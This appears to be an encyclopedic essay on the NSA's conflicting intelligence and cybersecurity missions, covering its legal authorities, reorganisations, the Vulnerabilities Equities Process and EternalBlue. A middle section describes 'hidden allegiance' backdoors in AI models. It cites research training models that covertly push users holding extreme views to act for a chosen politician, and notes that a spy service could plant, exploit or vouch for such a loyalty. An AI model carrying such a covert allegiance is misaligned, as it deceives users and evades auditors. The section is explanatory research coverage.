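# The NSA's conflicting offensive intelligence and defensive assurance missions

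## The two missions and why they conflict

The National Security Agency (NSA) is the United States government's organisation for cryptology, the making and breaking of codes. It is based at Fort Meade, Maryland, and is part of the Department of War, the current administration's name for the Department of Defense. According to *Американская разведслужба станет интеллектуальнее*, in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, the NSA has more than 30,000 military and civilian staff, more than the CIA. Its director answers to both the Secretary of War and the Director of National Intelligence.

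The agency has two jobs. The first is signals intelligence (SIGINT), which means obtaining information by intercepting communications and other electronic signals, or by breaking into the systems that carry them. The second is information assurance, which means protecting information systems against spying and tampering. The NSA now calls this second job cybersecurity, according to its *Mission & Values* statement.

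The customers for signals intelligence are the president, the National Security Council, senior military commanders, other executive branch officials and, where appropriate, Congress. In the White House's *Enhancing Safeguards for United States Signals Intelligence Activities* (2022), President Joe Biden described its purpose as giving national security decision-makers timely and accurate information. The agency also sends analysts and linguists into hostile areas to support troops, according to the NSA's *Mission & Combat Support*.

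Information assurance serves those who own and run the government's most sensitive systems in the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and the civilian departments that hold classified material. The NSA produces the codes that protect American weapons, supplies secure communications to forces at sea and in the air, and sets the protocols those forces use to exchange information with NATO allies.

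The NSA's 2004 web page *Mission* presented intelligence and information assurance as halves of a single goal, "information superiority". Intelligence would give the United States an information advantage over its adversaries, and assurance would keep others from gaining one over it. In practice, successful signals intelligence produces a document, such as a diplomatic cable whose sender believes it is private, while successful assurance means that an intrusion failed or never happened, which is hard to present in a briefing.

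### The legal basis of each mission

The NSA's authority to collect signals intelligence rests on *Executive Order 12333*, which President Ronald Reagan signed in 1981 and President George W. Bush amended in 2008. Section 1.7(c) lists the NSA director's duties. The director collects, processes and distributes signals intelligence, by clandestine means where necessary, for foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. No other department may do this work unless the Secretary of Defense delegates it. Under the same section, the director also acts as National Manager for National Security Systems, which is the defensive job, so one official is responsible for both missions.

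President George H. W. Bush set the terms of the defensive job on 5 July 1990 in the National Security Council's *National Policy for the Security of National Security Telecommunications and Information Systems* (1990), better known as National Security Directive 42. It made the NSA director National Manager for "national security systems", which are systems run by the government or its contractors that carry classified information or serve intelligence work, cryptology, the command of forces or the operation of weapons. The National Manager was to examine these systems for weaknesses that foreign services could exploit, approve the standards and equipment that protect them, and run a technical centre to "evaluate and certify" their security. The directive was not public until April 1992, when the National Security Council staff released it, with about two paragraphs removed, after the advocacy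 group Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility requested it under the Freedom of Information Act.

On 12 June 2026 President Donald Trump rescinded the 1990 directive in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) and re-established the post of National Manager under new terms. The director of the NSA still holds the post and must still run a technical centre that evaluates and certifies national security systems.

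Under section 9 of Trump's memorandum, no measure that carries out the memorandum may impede the activities of the intelligence agencies or the Department of War, and nothing in the memorandum confers authority to interfere with the means and methods of intelligence collection. The 1990 directive had a milder condition, which required the committee that oversaw the policy to follow the Director of Central Intelligence on the protection of intelligence sources and methods. Such clauses are common in presidential directives, and section 9 does not order the NSA to keep any flaw secret. However, the memorandum does not give a National Manager the authority to stop an intelligence operation for the sake of defence.

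### Why shared products set the missions against each other

The two missions hardly conflict when a government protects its secrets with equipment that nobody else uses. American codebreakers can keep secret every weakness they find in a foreign army's cipher machine without making any American less safe. The conflict becomes serious once the foreign army and the American government buy from the same suppliers.

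Bush's advisers saw the beginnings of this in 1990. The preamble to the National Security Council directive describes a growing supply of computing and telecommunications services in government and the private sector. It warns that many foreign states already had the means to exploit these services, and that terrorists and criminals could acquire them. Reliance on commercial technology has since become official policy. Under the White House memorandum of June 2026, the standards of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian body in the Commerce Department, are the minimum for national security systems unless the responsible committee decides otherwise, and accredited commercial cloud companies host some of those systems.

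The same holds for artificial intelligence. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump instructed national security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI, and to use customised or in-house systems where a commercial product would not meet security or mission needs. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, describes the United States as one of the largest customers of a technology it did not design and cannot replicate.

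Suppose that an NSA analyst finds a programming error in a widely sold router, the device that passes traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. The error lets anyone take control of the router without a password by sending it a specially constructed message. A foreign ministry and a US civilian hospital both use this model.

If the NSA tells nobody about the error, it can copy the ministry's traffic and use the router to reach the computers behind it. The hospital does not know that it has the same error. A criminal group that finds the error can enter the hospital's network in the same way and lock the patient records for ransom. The NSA did not create that danger, but it knew about the error and could have had it fixed.

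If the agency instead tells the manufacturer about the flaw, the manufacturer can write a patch and will offer it to every customer, including the ministry. The agency loses its intelligence source on the day the ministry installs the patch. The hospital benefits only once its own staff install it, and until then it may be worse off, because attackers can compare the patched software with the old version to find the flaw. This added risk falls as customers install the patch, whereas the flaw remains a danger for as long as the agency keeps it secret.

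There is also a middle course, and it is perhaps the most instructive. Under the White House memorandum, the National Manager may issue an emergency directive that tells agencies to protect their national security systems against a known threat. The NSA could have them block the dangerous message at the edge of their networks and say nothing in public. The government's secrets would then be safe and the ministry would remain open to interception. The hospital would be exactly as exposed as before. Nor would the National Manager have neglected a duty, because a civilian hospital's network is not a national security system, and Bush had expressly withheld authority over other systems in 1990. The NSA can satisfy both of its missions, as the law defines them, and leave the cost with a third party who has no say in the matter. (The course has a practical limit: the more agencies receive the instruction,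 the more people can guess what lies behind it.)

Officials use the term *equities* for the government's competing interests in such a flaw, chiefly exploiting it for intelligence and having it repaired. Agencies decide between them jointly through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process.

Much depends on how likely someone else is to find and use the same weakness. NOBUS, short for "nobody but us", is the belief that only the United States can exploit a given weakness. The error in the router is a poor candidate because any skilled person with the same device could find it. A better candidate would be a weakness that is useless without a secret key that only the NSA holds, or without computing power that no rival can afford. But NOBUS is a forecast about abilities that rivals hide, and it can be right when the agency makes it and wrong a few years later, because a rival may build the necessary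 computers or steal the key.

### Keeping, planting and vouching

The router contained an honest mistake by its manufacturer. Many accusations against the NSA are not about such mistakes, and accounts of the agency's history often conflate three acts that require different evidence.

*Keeping* a flaw means finding an existing weakness and not telling those who could repair it. The NSA contributes to the harm by withholding what it knows, not by creating the weakness, which others may find independently.

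*Planting* a flaw means causing a weakness that would not otherwise exist, for instance by altering a design, influencing a technical standard or tampering with a product on its way to the customer. The result is a backdoor, a deliberate, hidden way to defeat a system's protection or change its behaviour. Unlike someone who finds an accidental error, the planter can try to build the backdoor to the NOBUS pattern, so that it opens only with a key the planter holds. This makes planting look safer than it may turn out to be, because an outsider who discovers the backdoor and manages to replace the key gains the same access.

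*Vouching* for a product means telling others that it is sound. They then buy it, connect it to their networks and stop looking for faults, though the vouching itself adds no weakness. Vouching is the only one of the three acts that the National Manager's charter names as a duty, in the instruction to evaluate and certify.

Proof that the NSA kept quiet about a flaw in one product does not show that it planted one in another, and a planted flaw in one standard does not show that every approval the agency has given was dishonest. An approval may also be sincere but wrong because the examiners missed something. An agency that vouches for a router while keeping quiet about a flaw it knows about misleads the hospital more gravely than one that only keeps quiet, and vouching for a product that contains its own backdoor is worse still. The hospital cannot tell these cases apart, because it holds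 the same certificate in each.

How the NSA organises its staff affects who inside it knows what. Kommersant reports that in 2016 the agency began to merge its offensive and defensive personnel, putting those who look for weaknesses to exploit in the same organisation as those who look for weaknesses to repair.

### Hidden allegiance

An AI model can contain a kind of backdoor that has no real parallel in a router. A *hidden allegiance* is a planted disposition to covertly advance the interests of a particular person or organization. The research literature calls it a secret loyalty, and calls the person or organization it serves the *principal*. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) defines a model with a secret loyalty as one that works for its principal while appearing to operate normally.

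Lamerton and Roger distinguish a secret loyalty from the standard backdoor in a language model, which ties a fixed trigger to a fixed result. For example, a certain phrase in a request might cause the model to write a security hole into a program. A secret loyalty can be much looser. A type of situation may trigger it, and the model's response need not be set in advance. Lamerton and Roger trained models with a narrow version. These models behaved as ordinary assistants until a conversation showed that the user held extreme views that, if acted on, would help one chosen politician. In that case, the models were trained to encourage the user to act. The two researchers place the fixed-trigger backdoor and the general secret loyalty at opposite ends of one scale, with no sharp boundary between them.

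An intelligence service has the same options with an AI model as with the router. A foreign ministry might draft its negotiating positions with a commercial model that American agencies and companies also use. A service that had planted a hidden allegiance in that model could tilt the ministry's drafts. If it found an allegiance planted by someone else, it could keep the discovery secret, learn what triggers the behaviour, and use it. A service with a reputation for technical skill could also test the model and publish a pass, which is a statement that it reports no hidden allegiance.

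The AI Security Center, the NSA's unit for the security of AI systems, is the obvious candidate within the agency for such testing. This certifying role is hypothetical, since no known public document gives it to the center. In the White House memorandum on AI, Trump directed the NSA director, through the center and together with three other senior officials, to form partnerships with willing companies to help secure their most advanced technology, for example by sharing threat intelligence and holding joint exercises in attacking AI systems. He also told the director to help draw up standard methods for testing AI in national security use. Neither task amounts to certifying whom a model serves. The duty to certify in the second June memorandum concerns national security systems, so it would apply to a commercial model, if at all, only as a component of such a system.

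The idea is still plausible. The NSA has long experience in finding concealed weaknesses, access to secret information about what foreign services attempt, and an existing legal duty to certify sensitive systems. But some of that experience comes from exploiting weaknesses, which gives the agency reasons to hide what it knows. If the NSA declared that a model carries no hidden allegiance, people outside the agency might therefore doubt it.

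## How the agency has housed the two missions

Every NSA director of the past four decades has been responsible for both missions. The structure below the director has changed several times. It matters most when a defensive analyst and an intelligence officer disagree about what to do with the same flaw. If they work for different chiefs, the dispute has to go to someone senior, and each side has an advocate there. A shared chief can settle it quietly, and may well favour the mission with the larger staff and more visible results.

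### Civilian computers, 1984 to 1990

On 17 September 1984 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), a policy on the security of government telecommunications and computers. He made the NSA director National Manager for that field, under the Secretary of Defense, a forerunner of the post the director holds today. The policy also covered unclassified information whose loss could harm national security. Civilian departments hold a lot of this information, so the NSA, which had mainly protected military and diplomatic communications, gained a say in how those departments secured their computers.

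In October 1986 John Poindexter, the president's national security adviser, went further, issuing a definition of sensitive information that covered government interests besides national security, including economic and financial ones. Members of Congress objected to giving a secretive part of the Defense Department influence over civilian data. The White House withdrew Poindexter's policy in March 1987, but Congress still passed the Computer Security Act of 1987, and Reagan signed it in January 1988.

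The Computer Security Act of 1987 made the National Bureau of Standards, a Commerce Department agency renamed NIST in 1988, responsible for security standards for unclassified federal computers. The NSA kept responsibility for classified systems and those that serve military and intelligence purposes. Because the bureau had far fewer cryptographers than the NSA, Congress told the bureau to draw on the NSA's technical advice where appropriate. In a 1989 agreement, the two agencies set up a joint working group with three members from each. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1994 that the agreement appeared to give the NSA more authority than Congress had envisaged in the act.

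President George H. W. Bush's 1990 directive replaced NSDD-145 and limited the National Manager's role to national security systems. Formally, the NSA was now responsible for protecting secrets and NIST for everything else. But the NSA continued to advise NIST, whose standards manufacturers build into products that governments, companies and individuals buy worldwide.

### The proposal for a separate agency

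From 2000, the NSA had a separate directorate for each mission. The Signals Intelligence Directorate handled offensive intelligence, the Information Assurance Directorate handled defense, and the heads of both reported to the agency's director.

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor, had taken from the NSA. President Barack Obama then appointed a Review Group of five advisers: Richard Clarke and Michael Morell, who had both held senior security posts, and the academics Geoffrey Stone, Cass Sunstein and Peter Swire. Their December 2013 report, *Liberty and Security in a Changing World*, proposed in Recommendation 25 to take the Information Assurance Directorate out of the NSA and make it a separate agency within the Defense Department. Its chief would answer to the office that handled cyber policy for the Secretary of Defense instead of reporting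 through intelligence channels.

Their main reason was the conflict of interest. Staff who have found a way into a device or network may be reluctant to see it patched, and a successful break-in impresses senior managers more than the daily work of defence.

The group also thought that the directorate's work no longer fit within a foreign intelligence agency. The directorate had begun with military communications, but by 2013 it was also helping to secure other government networks and contributing to the security of private ones. Private companies own most of the systems that need protection, and the experts the group consulted doubted that the NSA was committed to protecting those systems. A new agency might win back some trust.

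The group conceded that the best technical argument against its proposal was that people learn to defend systems by attacking them, and to attack them by defending them. It therefore wanted the two sides to keep exchanging expertise after the split. Ideally, it would have made the directorate the core of the Department of Homeland Security's cyber staff, but it expected Congress to resist moving the money out of the defence budget.

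The recommendation would have moved the conflict to a higher level without ending it. The Secretary of Defense would have been the first official with authority over both agencies, and military commanders under the Secretary are among the main users of NSA intelligence. Still, the head of the defensive agency could have taken a dispute outside the NSA without being overruled by its director. Germany has kept its information security office separate from its foreign intelligence service since 1991.

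Obama did not adopt the recommendation. In 2016 the NSA instead introduced a plan to merge its offensive and defensive missions, which Just Security's *When the NSA Merges Its Offense and Defense, Encryption Loses* treated as a flat rejection of the group's advice.

### NSA21

Admiral Michael Rogers, then the director, presented the plan to his staff on 4 February 2016 as NSA21, short for "NSA in the 21st Century". Four days later, the NSA (2016) publicly announced a two-year programme with six new directorates: Workforce and Support Activities, Business Management and Acquisition, Engagement and Policy, Operations, Capabilities, and Research. It said its core missions of foreign signals intelligence and information assurance "remain unchanged".

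Rogers dissolved both the Signals Intelligence Directorate and the Information Assurance Directorate. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *NSA reorganizing, with eye on digital threats*, the new Directorate of Operations combined the operational elements of the two. The remaining assurance work went to the Capabilities Directorate, along with the staff of the old Technology Directorate. MeriTalk's *The Situation Report* instead said that all of the roughly 3,000 people who performed information assurance moved into Operations. The Inquirer's account is probably more accurate, because the Information Assurance Directorate also developed equipment and techniques, work that fits poorly in an operations department.

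Tailored Access Operations, the elite hacking unit the NSA had founded in 1997 to break into the hardest foreign targets, became Computer Network Operations. The people who wrote its intrusion tools and the people who used them ended up in different parts of the agency.

Curtis Dukes, the last head of the Information Assurance Directorate, became deputy national manager for national security systems. Federal News Network reported that he would oversee the assurance portfolio and how it applied to all six directorates. The role gave him a broader view of the agency but less control, because the people who did the assurance work now had other chiefs. In August 2016, CyberScoop's *NSA seeks to reassure on merging cyber defense, offense* quoted the historian Matthew Aid, who expected the assurance staff to go to the same meetings and do the same work as before but said, "it's being demoted."

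Estimates differ on how much larger the signals intelligence side was than the assurance side. The Philadelphia Inquirer put it at about eight times the size, or some 24,000 people, while Aid put it at only about double. The Inquirer's estimate fits better with an agency of around 30,000, though the two estimates may count different staff. By either estimate, the assurance staff were entering a department in which most of their colleagues, and most of the candidates for its senior posts, came from signals intelligence.

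#### The case for integration

Rogers argued that the old structure kept apart people who needed each other. He told an audience at the Atlantic Council in January 2016 that the agency had created two "cylinders of excellence" "and then built walls of granite between them".

Chris Inglis, a former deputy director, explained the reasoning to CyberScoop. He said that adversaries and friends no longer have separate networks, because "there's only one global network", and that whatever the agency learns in one mission should strengthen the other. For example, an intelligence officer inside a foreign service's computers may see the tools it is preparing to use against American departments, and a defender who hears of them in time can block them. Dukes could point to a growing need for such help. He said that in the previous two years his staff had supported the response to every major incident,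 including intrusions at the State Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps federal employees' records.

Inglis argued that under the old structure, the head of signals intelligence could regard defence as somebody else's problem. The head of a joint Operations directorate would have to answer for both missions, and Inglis thought that person should treat defence as "job one". He acknowledged that the much larger intelligence component could overwhelm the assurance component, and urged the agency's leaders to protect the assurance staff's expertise. His argument therefore depended on later directors acting as he hoped, which the new structure did not require them to do.

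Adam Schiff, then the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, was among the lawmakers who accepted that the two missions had blended. He said that a vulnerability to be patched at home is often a chance to collect intelligence abroad. The case for keeping the missions separate rests mainly on the same observation.

#### The critics' fears

Supporters of the Information Assurance Directorate worried most about its relationships with companies, which it had spent more than a decade building. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that they feared companies would be less willing to work with the defensive staff once those staff were seen as part of the arm that hacks into networks. The directorate had worked with Microsoft for almost two years, from 2012 to 2014, against "pass the hash", a technique in which an intruder steals the scrambled form of a password and uses it to log in without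 learning the password. Such work requires a company to discuss unrepaired weaknesses in its products, and the NSA's offensive side looks for those same weaknesses.

According to MeriTalk, privacy groups had a more serious suspicion, that keeping assurance so close to espionage would let the agency insert backdoors into commercial products whenever it wanted. NSA officials replied that intelligence improved their defensive advice. They cited their continuing work with Microsoft and with the developers of Linux, a free operating system that runs much of the internet, and the unclassified warnings they sent to owners of critical infrastructure. These examples show that the agency did useful defensive work, but not whether it also planted backdoors.

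A Just Security article proposed that Congress respond by removing NIST's legal duty, which was still in force, to consult the NSA about cryptographic standards. NIST could then decide when to consult the agency and on what terms. The article also proposed an independent public body that would look for weaknesses in cryptographic systems only to repair them, which went further than the Review Group had.

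### What the old separation had protected

There is little evidence for the critics' assumption that the separate directorates had given the defensive mission some protection that the merger would remove.

NSA insiders disagreed about how separate the two sides had been. Dickie George, a mathematician at the agency from 1970 to 2011 who held a senior post in the Information Assurance Directorate, told CyberScoop that offence and defence had always involved "the same people, the same techniques" and that the two sides had always talked. That is hard to reconcile with Rogers's walls of granite. Perhaps George was thinking of the technical experts, who shared methods freely, and Rogers of the managers, who guarded their budgets and staff. If George is right, critics overstated the risks of the merger and Rogers overstated its benefits.

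The best-known accusation against the NSA's defensive work also dates from the years when the two missions were housed separately. In 2006, a decade before NSA21, NIST published a standard containing Dual EC, a method of generating random numbers that critics accuse the NSA of deliberately weakening. NIST included it even though the Information Assurance Directorate had its own head and staff at the time, and a different department had been legally responsible for civilian standards for eighteen years.

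The defensive directorate may even have made the standard easier to undermine. NIST consulted the NSA partly because the defensive staff knew so much about sound encryption, and according to Just Security, the agency used that relationship to undermine the standard. If the defensive staff knew, they put their own mission second. Otherwise, the separation between the directorates kept them from knowing what their colleagues were doing while their reputation continued to reassure NIST, which would have left outsiders no safer.

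The Review Group found both a conflict of interest and a lack of trust in 2013, when the two directorates were still separate. Before 2016, the defenders had a chief who spoke for them, a staff that he commanded, and a point of contact for companies. This helped them in arguments inside the agency, but only the director could settle those arguments, and he was also in charge of the spying.

### The Cybersecurity Directorate

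The new structure formally became fully operational in December 2017, but less than two years later the NSA partly reversed it. General Paul Nakasone, who had succeeded Rogers in 2018, set up a Cybersecurity Directorate to prevent and eradicate threats to national security systems and to the companies that supply the armed forces. It began work on 1 October 2019. Security Magazine's *NSA to Launch Cybersecurity Directorate* (2019) quoted the agency's promise that the directorate would "reinvigorate our white hat mission". A white hat is a hacker who looks for weaknesses so that they can be fixed.

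Under Nakasone, the defensive mission again had its own directorate and chief. The new directorate's first chief, Anne Neuberger, reported directly to him, whereas the assurance staff in Operations had worked under a head who was also responsible for espionage. The NSA said the directorate would open the door to partners and customers. This wording suggests that the agency's leaders thought defence had lost ground since 2016, although organisations tend to describe any new unit as an improvement.

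He gave the defenders their own chain of command again but kept them in close contact with the attackers, as Rogers had wanted. The NSA said the directorate "unifies" foreign intelligence and cyber defence, and drew its staff from several parts of the agency, including the hacking group in Operations. Neuberger had been deputy director of Operations. She had also led the NSA's part in the Russia Small Group, a team that worked against Russian interference in American elections, which the agency held up as a model for using intelligence in defence.

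Critics had feared that industry would stop cooperating with the NSA, and in particular that companies would tell it less about unrepaired flaws. The agency later built a Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with companies and offers free security services to military contractors. Some companies are therefore still willing to work with the NSA, but the center's existence is not evidence of how much they tell it about such flaws.

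### Five mission centers

Around the start of Trump's second term, the NSA began another reorganisation, EVO25, which would have consolidated its offices. According to *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026), many saw it as a way to avoid a scheme imposed by the U.S. DOGE Service, the administration's cost-cutting body. The agency eventually abandoned EVO25.

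General Joshua Rudd became director in March 2026, after a career mostly in special operations. Like his predecessors, he also heads U.S. Cyber Command, which runs military operations in computer networks. In July the hacking group went back to its old name, Tailored Access Operations, and the change seems to have reunited the people who build its tools with the people who use them. In early September Rudd told the agency's staff that he would create five mission centers, for China, cybersecurity, artificial intelligence, combat support and global intelligence.

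The NSA did not respond when reporters asked about the plan, so most of the detail comes from current and former officials who spoke anonymously. Matishak's sources said that the centers would replace the existing directorates. The Washington Post's sources, whose account appears in Spanish in Infobae's *La Agencia de Seguridad Nacional de Estados Unidos inicia una histórica reestructuración* (2026), did not know whether the centers would replace the directorates or be added above them. If the centers replace them, the Cybersecurity Directorate will presumably become the core of the cybersecurity center, though nobody has confirmed this. Otherwise, it may survive under a new layer of management.

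Each center is to have a mission director with the effective powers of an NSA deputy director. Rudd told senior officials that he might choose some directors from outside the agency, which alarmed some people close to it. He expected the directors' designs for the new organisations by the end of September, wanted to begin in mid-October and set mid-January 2027 as the date for full operation. The Daily Beast's *Trump’s Spy Agency ‘Begging’ Ex-Staff to Return Amid Massive Overhaul* repeated a former official's explanation for the hurry. The official said Rudd had admitted that "they don't know how they are going to do it", so the agency would rush into decisions that it could reverse.

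Tailored Access Operations is to move under the mission director for global intelligence, with a significantly larger budget. The people who break into foreign networks and the people who protect American ones would then answer to different chiefs of equal rank. That would resemble the structure before 2016 more than NSA21. Matishak's sources said that Rudd wanted to get intelligence to the battlefield faster, so protecting the defensive mission does not seem to have been the aim.

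Matishak also found current and former officials who are still angry about NSA21 and consider it a failure. Another former official told the Post that the agency had never finished it, despite its formal completion in 2017. The officials Matishak describes complained that the merger had created more bureaucratic confusion, which does not prove the critics of 2016 right, because a structure can be confusing without favouring either mission.

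Nakasone, whose own directorate is now at stake, has been more favorable to the new plan. At a conference on 6 October he called the overhaul "probably necessary" and said its success would depend on how the agency carried it out (Otto, 2026, *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’*). He sits on the board of OpenAI, one of the companies whose models the NSA might examine. By 2 November the agency was also recruiting, and Intelligence Online's *En parallèle de sa réorganisation, la NSA relance ses embauches* (2026) presented the hiring campaign and the five centers as efforts to make the NSA more agile after the disruption of Trump's first months in office.

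#### The AI Security Center's place

The AI Security Center has since changed its name to the Super Intelligence Security Center, in line with the administration's preferred term. The NSA (2026) used the new name on 20 October in advice about AI systems that act outside their users' intent. The agency's website menu listed the unit under the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, next to a page on standards and certifications. That puts it on the defensive side of the agency, where it has been since it began in 2023. But a website menu is weak evidence during a reorganisation, and Matishak's sources could not say what would become of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center itself.

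Rudd could leave the unit with the cybersecurity chief or move it to the new center for artificial intelligence. The choice would matter a good deal if the unit ever certified models. The NSA under Rudd has been an eager user of commercial AI. It has given its staff an AI tool called "Ask Mary", according to Infobae, and got round a Pentagon ban on Anthropic to use Mythos, one of the company's most advanced models. The AI mission director seems likely to take charge of the agency's use of commercial AI, though no official has described the job. If so, examiners in the new center would report to the person who most needs the companies' goodwill and models. Under the cybersecurity chief, they would report to someone whose main duty is defence, as the staff of the Information Assurance Directorate did when NIST adopted Dual EC.

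As far as is publicly known in December 2026, Rudd has not announced which of the two will have the unit.

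## How the government decides to disclose or keep a flaw

The NSA's director can settle disputes between the agency's offensive and defensive staff, but officially he cannot decide alone whether to disclose a flaw they have found or keep it secret. Since 2010, that decision has belonged to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), in which officials from several departments weigh disclosure against secrecy. The process covers *zero-days*, flaws that a product's maker does not know about and so has not fixed.

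At first the agencies largely ignored the review process. Michael Daniel, Obama's cybersecurity adviser, said that between 2010 and 2013 only the NSA reviewed flaws, and that it did so internally without bringing them to the National Security Council. His account appears in Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*.

The public learned of the process in 2014, after researchers found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that many websites used to encrypt their traffic. Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known about Heartbleed for at least two years. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence denied this and supported its denial by revealing that the government had a formal procedure that favoured disclosure. It did not mention that the agencies had failed to follow the procedure for its first three years.

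The White House published the current charter, the *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, on 15 November 2017. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) presented it as a response to demands for openness, which had grown after a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked NSA attack tools. Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator and a former head of Tailored Access Operations, defended keeping some flaws secret. According to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017), he thought the government needed them against "extremely capable actors" who might otherwise go undetected.

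### The charter's rules

Under the charter, an agency must submit any flaw that is newly discovered and not publicly known. "Newly discovered" means found since 16 February 2010, when the first version took effect. A flaw counts as "publicly known" if information about it is in the public domain or if only the vendor knows about it.

Suppose the agency in the router example follows the rules. It sends the process's executive secretariat a description of the error, the products affected and a recommendation to disclose or withhold. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies, which then have five business days to say whether the decision would affect their work. If they disagree, the case goes to the Equities Review Board, which votes if it cannot reach consensus. An agency that loses the vote can appeal through the National Security Council.

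If the board decides to disclose a flaw, the agency that found it normally has seven business days to tell the manufacturer. If the board decides to withhold the flaw, it reviews that decision every year until someone discloses or repairs the flaw. When the government learns that criminals or a foreign service are exploiting a withheld flaw, the board has one business day to reconsider.

The NSA is the executive secretariat for the process. It gets no extra vote for this role, but its staff circulate every submission and keep the records needed to check the process. The board has ten members: the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA, and the departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Commerce and Defense. Both intelligence and assurance staff from the NSA take part as members of the Defense Department's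 delegation. Commerce and Treasury have mainly defensive interests. Justice and Homeland Security have both defensive and offensive interests because they include the FBI and the Secret Service, respectively.

The members are to consider how widely people use the product, how much they depend on it, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, how much harm it could do, and whether users would install a patch. They weigh these factors against the flaw's value for intelligence, military operations or law enforcement, and whether the government could get the same result another way. They also consider how relations with industry and other countries would be affected if it became known that the government knew about the flaw. The charter assigns no weights to these factors, so two officials can agree about each one and still vote differently.

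Officials often have to guess at the answers when they weigh whether to disclose a flaw. Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, told Zero Day that even Microsoft struggles to judge the risk from a flaw in its own code, because other companies build that code into medical devices, banking machines and industrial equipment. She doubted that the government could do better.

The board can also choose something between disclosure and silence. It may give protective advice to selected organisations, restrict how the government uses the flaw, or inform the manufacturer by "indirect means", which the charter does not explain. The rules therefore allow the middle course in the router example, in which the NSA protects government networks and tells nobody else.

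#### Exemptions

The board does not decide on some flaws because the government bought them under a non-disclosure agreement or received them from a foreign partner on terms that limit what it can do with them. Agencies must still report these flaws to the board's chair and tell the other members how many they have excluded.

The exemption for flaws bought under non-disclosure agreements is hard to justify by the charter's own criteria. Zero Day points out that a seller has reason to demand such an agreement when it wants to sell the same flaw to other customers. A secret flaw that others can buy is far from NOBUS, yet the agreement exempts it from review.

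Another rule requires an agency that finds a flaw in government-built equipment certified by the NSA, or in any cryptographic function the NSA has approved, to report it to the NSA, which takes responsibility for the flaw and submits it to the process. This makes technical sense because the NSA knows the equipment best. It also means that the NSA is the first to receive evidence that its own certification was wrong.

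The charter is presidential policy, and Congress has written only the reporting requirement into law, so a president can change the rest without a vote. Jason Healey, a Columbia University researcher, told Zero Day that a new administration could easily reverse the presumption and keep flaws unless it saw a reason to disclose them.

### The published count

The government has long claimed that it discloses more than 90 percent of the flaws that go through review. The only annual figures it has published are in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, a single page that Senator Ron Wyden released as the Biden administration was ending. In fiscal 2023 the government disclosed 39 flaws to vendors or the public. Of these, 29 were new submissions and 10 were flaws from earlier years that the board had reconsidered. No count for a later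 year appears to be public.

The page does not give the number of flaws withheld, so nobody can use it to check the 90 percent claim. The 29 new disclosures could be 90 percent of the year's new cases, in which case the board kept about three, or half of them, in which case it kept 29. The ten reconsidered flaws show that the government had been withholding at least ten, but not for how long, or whether it reversed its decision because somebody else had begun to use them.

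Congress also asked how many disclosed flaws manufacturers later patched. The office replied that the intelligence agencies do not collect that information. This gap is strange because the main argument for disclosure in the process is that it leads to repairs. The law called for figures going back to 2018, and the office has not published them.

The exempted flaws are missing too, although the congressional intelligence committees receive a classified report that covers them. Wyden's office told Zero Day that this was not enough for proper oversight. An aide said the public still could not tell how often agencies with offensive missions outvoted those with defensive ones.

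### EternalBlue

The best-documented case of the NSA keeping a flaw involves Microsoft Windows. A tool the NSA called EternalBlue exploited an error in the part of Windows that shares files and printers over a network. By sending a computer a specially constructed message, an intruder could run any program on it. The intruder needed no password, and the user did not have to click on anything.

In May 2017, Ellen Nakashima and Craig Timberg of The Washington Post reported, based on interviews with former officials, that the NSA had used the tool for more than five years. The NSA therefore first used it in about 2011 or 2012, when, according to Daniel, the agency was still reviewing flaws on its own. Some officials had discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough to tell Microsoft about. The agency kept the flaw secret, and one former employee described the resulting intelligence as "unreal".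 No public record shows whether the interagency board ever considered the flaw.

The Shadow Brokers first appeared on 13 August 2016, with a sample of NSA tools for attacking network equipment. In January 2017 they advertised a set of Windows tools. The NSA warned Microsoft at some point before 14 March, when Microsoft released a patch. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April.

Four weeks later, on 12 May, someone released WannaCry, a program that locked victims' files and demanded a ransom. It used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Hospitals in England turned patients away, and the National Audit Office later estimated that they had cancelled more than 19,000 appointments. The spread slowed when Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, registered a web address that the program checked before running. The United States later blamed North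 Korea for the attack.

NotPetya followed on 27 June. Attackers planted it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and it spread through company networks using EternalBlue and a related NSA tool, along with passwords it collected from infected machines. The passwords let it enter computers that already had Microsoft's patch. It looked like ransomware, but victims had no practical way to recover their files. Victims included the shipping company Maersk and the drug manufacturer Merck. The White House blamed the Russian military and put the damage at about $10 billion.

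The NSA did not write the faulty code, steal the tool or launch either attack. When WannaCry struck, many victims had not installed Microsoft's patch, which had been available for 59 days. But users who did not patch within two months might well have done so within five years, if only by replacing their computers. The NSA also gave Microsoft the chance to write a patch only after losing the tool, or having strong reason to think it was lost. The Washington Times (2017) counted attacks made with lost government tools among the concerns surrounding the charter's release that November.

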